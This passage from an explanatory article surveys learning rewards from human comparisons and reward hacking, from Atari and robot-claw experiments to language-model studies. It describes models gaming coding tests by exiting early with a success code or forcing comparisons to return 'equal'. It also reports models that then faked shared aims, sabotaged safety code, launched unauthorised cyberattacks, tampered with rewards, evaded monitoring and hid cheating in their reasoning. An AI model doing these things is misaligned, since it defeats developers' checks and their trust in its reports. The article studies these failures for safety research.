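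For each Atari game, they collected 5,500 human comparisons, which took roughly five hours and covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. They estimated the cost at roughly $36 for labour at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing.

They also simulated a perfect judge, which always preferred the clip with more points. Agents trained on 3,300 of its answers matched or came close to agents trained on the real score in Beam Rider and Pong. They eventually came close in Seaquest and Q*bert, but never did in Breakout or Space Invaders. Agents trained on human answers usually did about as well as those trained on simulated ones, or slightly worse. In Q*bert they failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, they did better than an agent trained on the score. An agent driving at random rarely overtakes another car, so the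 score gave it little to learn from, while people also favoured clips in which the car was getting closer to overtaking.

Agents can also learn behaviour from comparisons when no score rewards it. With about 1,300 comparisons, an agent learned to drive alongside other cars in Enduro, and with 900, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

The comparisons have to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless, repetitive rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the task from the early clips, and no one corrected it as the agents' play changed.

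Continuing feedback does not help if the people giving it are fooled. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of this research described a simulated robot claw that was supposed to grasp an object. The claw instead moved between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping the object, and the people judging the clips approved. The reward model had predicted their judgements correctly, but the judgements were wrong, and more comparisons from the same angle would have reinforced this behaviour. The researchers added lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

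### Adding demonstrations

Like the score, comparisons are of little use when an agent never reaches anything interesting, since people then have nothing to compare. Ibarz and colleagues therefore combined comparisons with recordings of an expert playing nine Atari games. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings, then trained on a reward model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them from a simulated judge. The experimenters also blacked out the on-screen score so that the agent could not infer rewards from it.

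About 1,000 comparisons were enough for agents to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress. The table compares average scores in six games. The last two columns show agents that had the same demonstrations but trained on different rewards.

| Game | Expert's recordings | Learned reward | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
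| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward was at a disadvantage because it had feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience. But some of the gap comes from the method itself. A person who prefers 100 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 11 to 10, so comparisons convey the size of a reward poorly, much as clipping does. In Seaquest, the comparisons failed to convey how much more bringing rescued divers to the surface is worth than shooting enemies.

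Human judges led to clearly worse results than the simulated judge in three games, partly because they rewarded what they thought would help. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the player died, although dying loses no points, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. They also got 5% to 10% of the comparisons wrong, which did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge.

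Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from their most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited flaws in the reward model, and their predicted reward rose sharply while their real scores collapsed. When comparisons continued during training, the judge could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common, and Ibarz and colleagues found no persistent reward hacking.

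That result is encouraging, but it relied mostly on a judge that always had access to the real score. Wang and colleagues warn that when a model and its grader keep adapting to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. The claw is a simple example.

### Optimising a learned reward too hard

Later work measured how the same failure develops in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one fixed reward model in place of human judges, trained a second one to imitate it, and then trained language models on the imitation. At first the true reward rose along with the imitation's. Then it fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve follows the formula

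true reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the initial model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. With α at 2 and β at 1, for example, the true reward is 2 when K is 1, peaks at 2.7 when K is 7.4, falls back to nearly 2 when K is 25, and reaches zero when K is about 55.

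Developers can stop near the peak or subtract a penalty for drift, but they need to know where the peak is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original study found no clear rule for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons.

Leaving out the reward model does not solve the problem. Some methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. Answers often gain undeserved marks through their length, but correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

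A more selective remedy is to trust a reward less where it is uncertain. Singha trains several value networks, collects ratings from several annotators, and gives less weight to a reward when the networks disagree with each other or the annotators do. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated tasks, but the annotators were simulated too. The method also assumes that rewards are most wrong where disagreement is greatest. That assumption would fail if, for example, everyone watching the claw wrongly agreed that it was holding the object.

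### When learning to cheat spreads

A faulty grader can do damage beyond the task it grades. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a language model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. One trick ends the program with a success code before the tests run. Another makes every comparison between two values return "equal".

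The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

The most surprising remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. This reduced other misconduct by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The likely explanation is that a model becomes more willing to do forbidden things in general when it is rewarded for something it believes is forbidden. If it has permission, it learns only that way of cheating.

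Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK's AI Security Institute found less spread from cheating to other misconduct when they repeated the experiment on open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models usually learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. One of the worst models misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests, but 10.8 of those 12.8 points came from a single test, in which it could frame a colleague and misbehaved 65% of the time. In two of the four models, the documents describing the tricks raised misconduct before any reinforcement learning, so cheating was not the only cause.

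They also found a possible drawback to penalising drift. With the penalty, models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A developer who relied on that reasoning could miss the cheating.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned. Anthropic's *training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a case between that and broad misalignment, in which researchers trained a large model on 80 environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, all to succeed at the task. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation or of sabotaging research. This looks more like reward-seeking than general malice, though a cyberattack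 is equally harmful with either motive.

### Limits of giving permission

Telling a model during training that bad behaviour is acceptable may hide the behaviour instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad examples, such as insecure code, with prompts that made the behaviour acceptable. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one from training, even if the new prompt was innocent or had the opposite meaning.

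Mixing bad examples with good ones had the same effect. When 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, 22% were misaligned. A developer who ran only the ordinary questions would have concluded that the model was safe.

These experiments trained models to copy examples, while MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues found that the problem shrank but did not disappear when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, so the remedy may work better in real training than in most of their tests.

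The difficulty remains when an invented word replaces the permission. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that every prompt containing the word raised misconduct, and that prompts negating it often did too. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a further training stage in which the model sees the original permission again and learns to answer as if it were absent. This targets the known trigger, so the developer still has to check prompts that resemble it.

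### Matching the repair to the fault

Patching the game is a good fix for a programming error such as the one in Q*bert. In CoastRunners, the reward itself has to change, but progress around the course would be easy to measure, so learning a reward from people would be unnecessary work.

Constraints suit harms, such as collisions, that designers can identify and measure but cannot weigh against the rest of the score. Worst-case planning suits a robot that can stop and ask for help when it meets something new. It would be a bad choice for Montezuma's Revenge, because an agent that avoided the unfamiliar would never leave the first room.

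Comparisons are most useful when people can see success in a short clip but no simple measurement captures it. They need demonstrations if success is rare, and a different kind of feedback if a few large rewards matter most. None of these repairs would have helped the CoinRun agent, which already had a correct reward and needed training levels with the coin in other places.

When a language model cheats on coding tests, developers should first fix the tests. Giving the model permission to cheat is a second defence, against the cheating they fail to find. They should check the effect of that permission with prompts that look like the training tasks as well as with ordinary questions.
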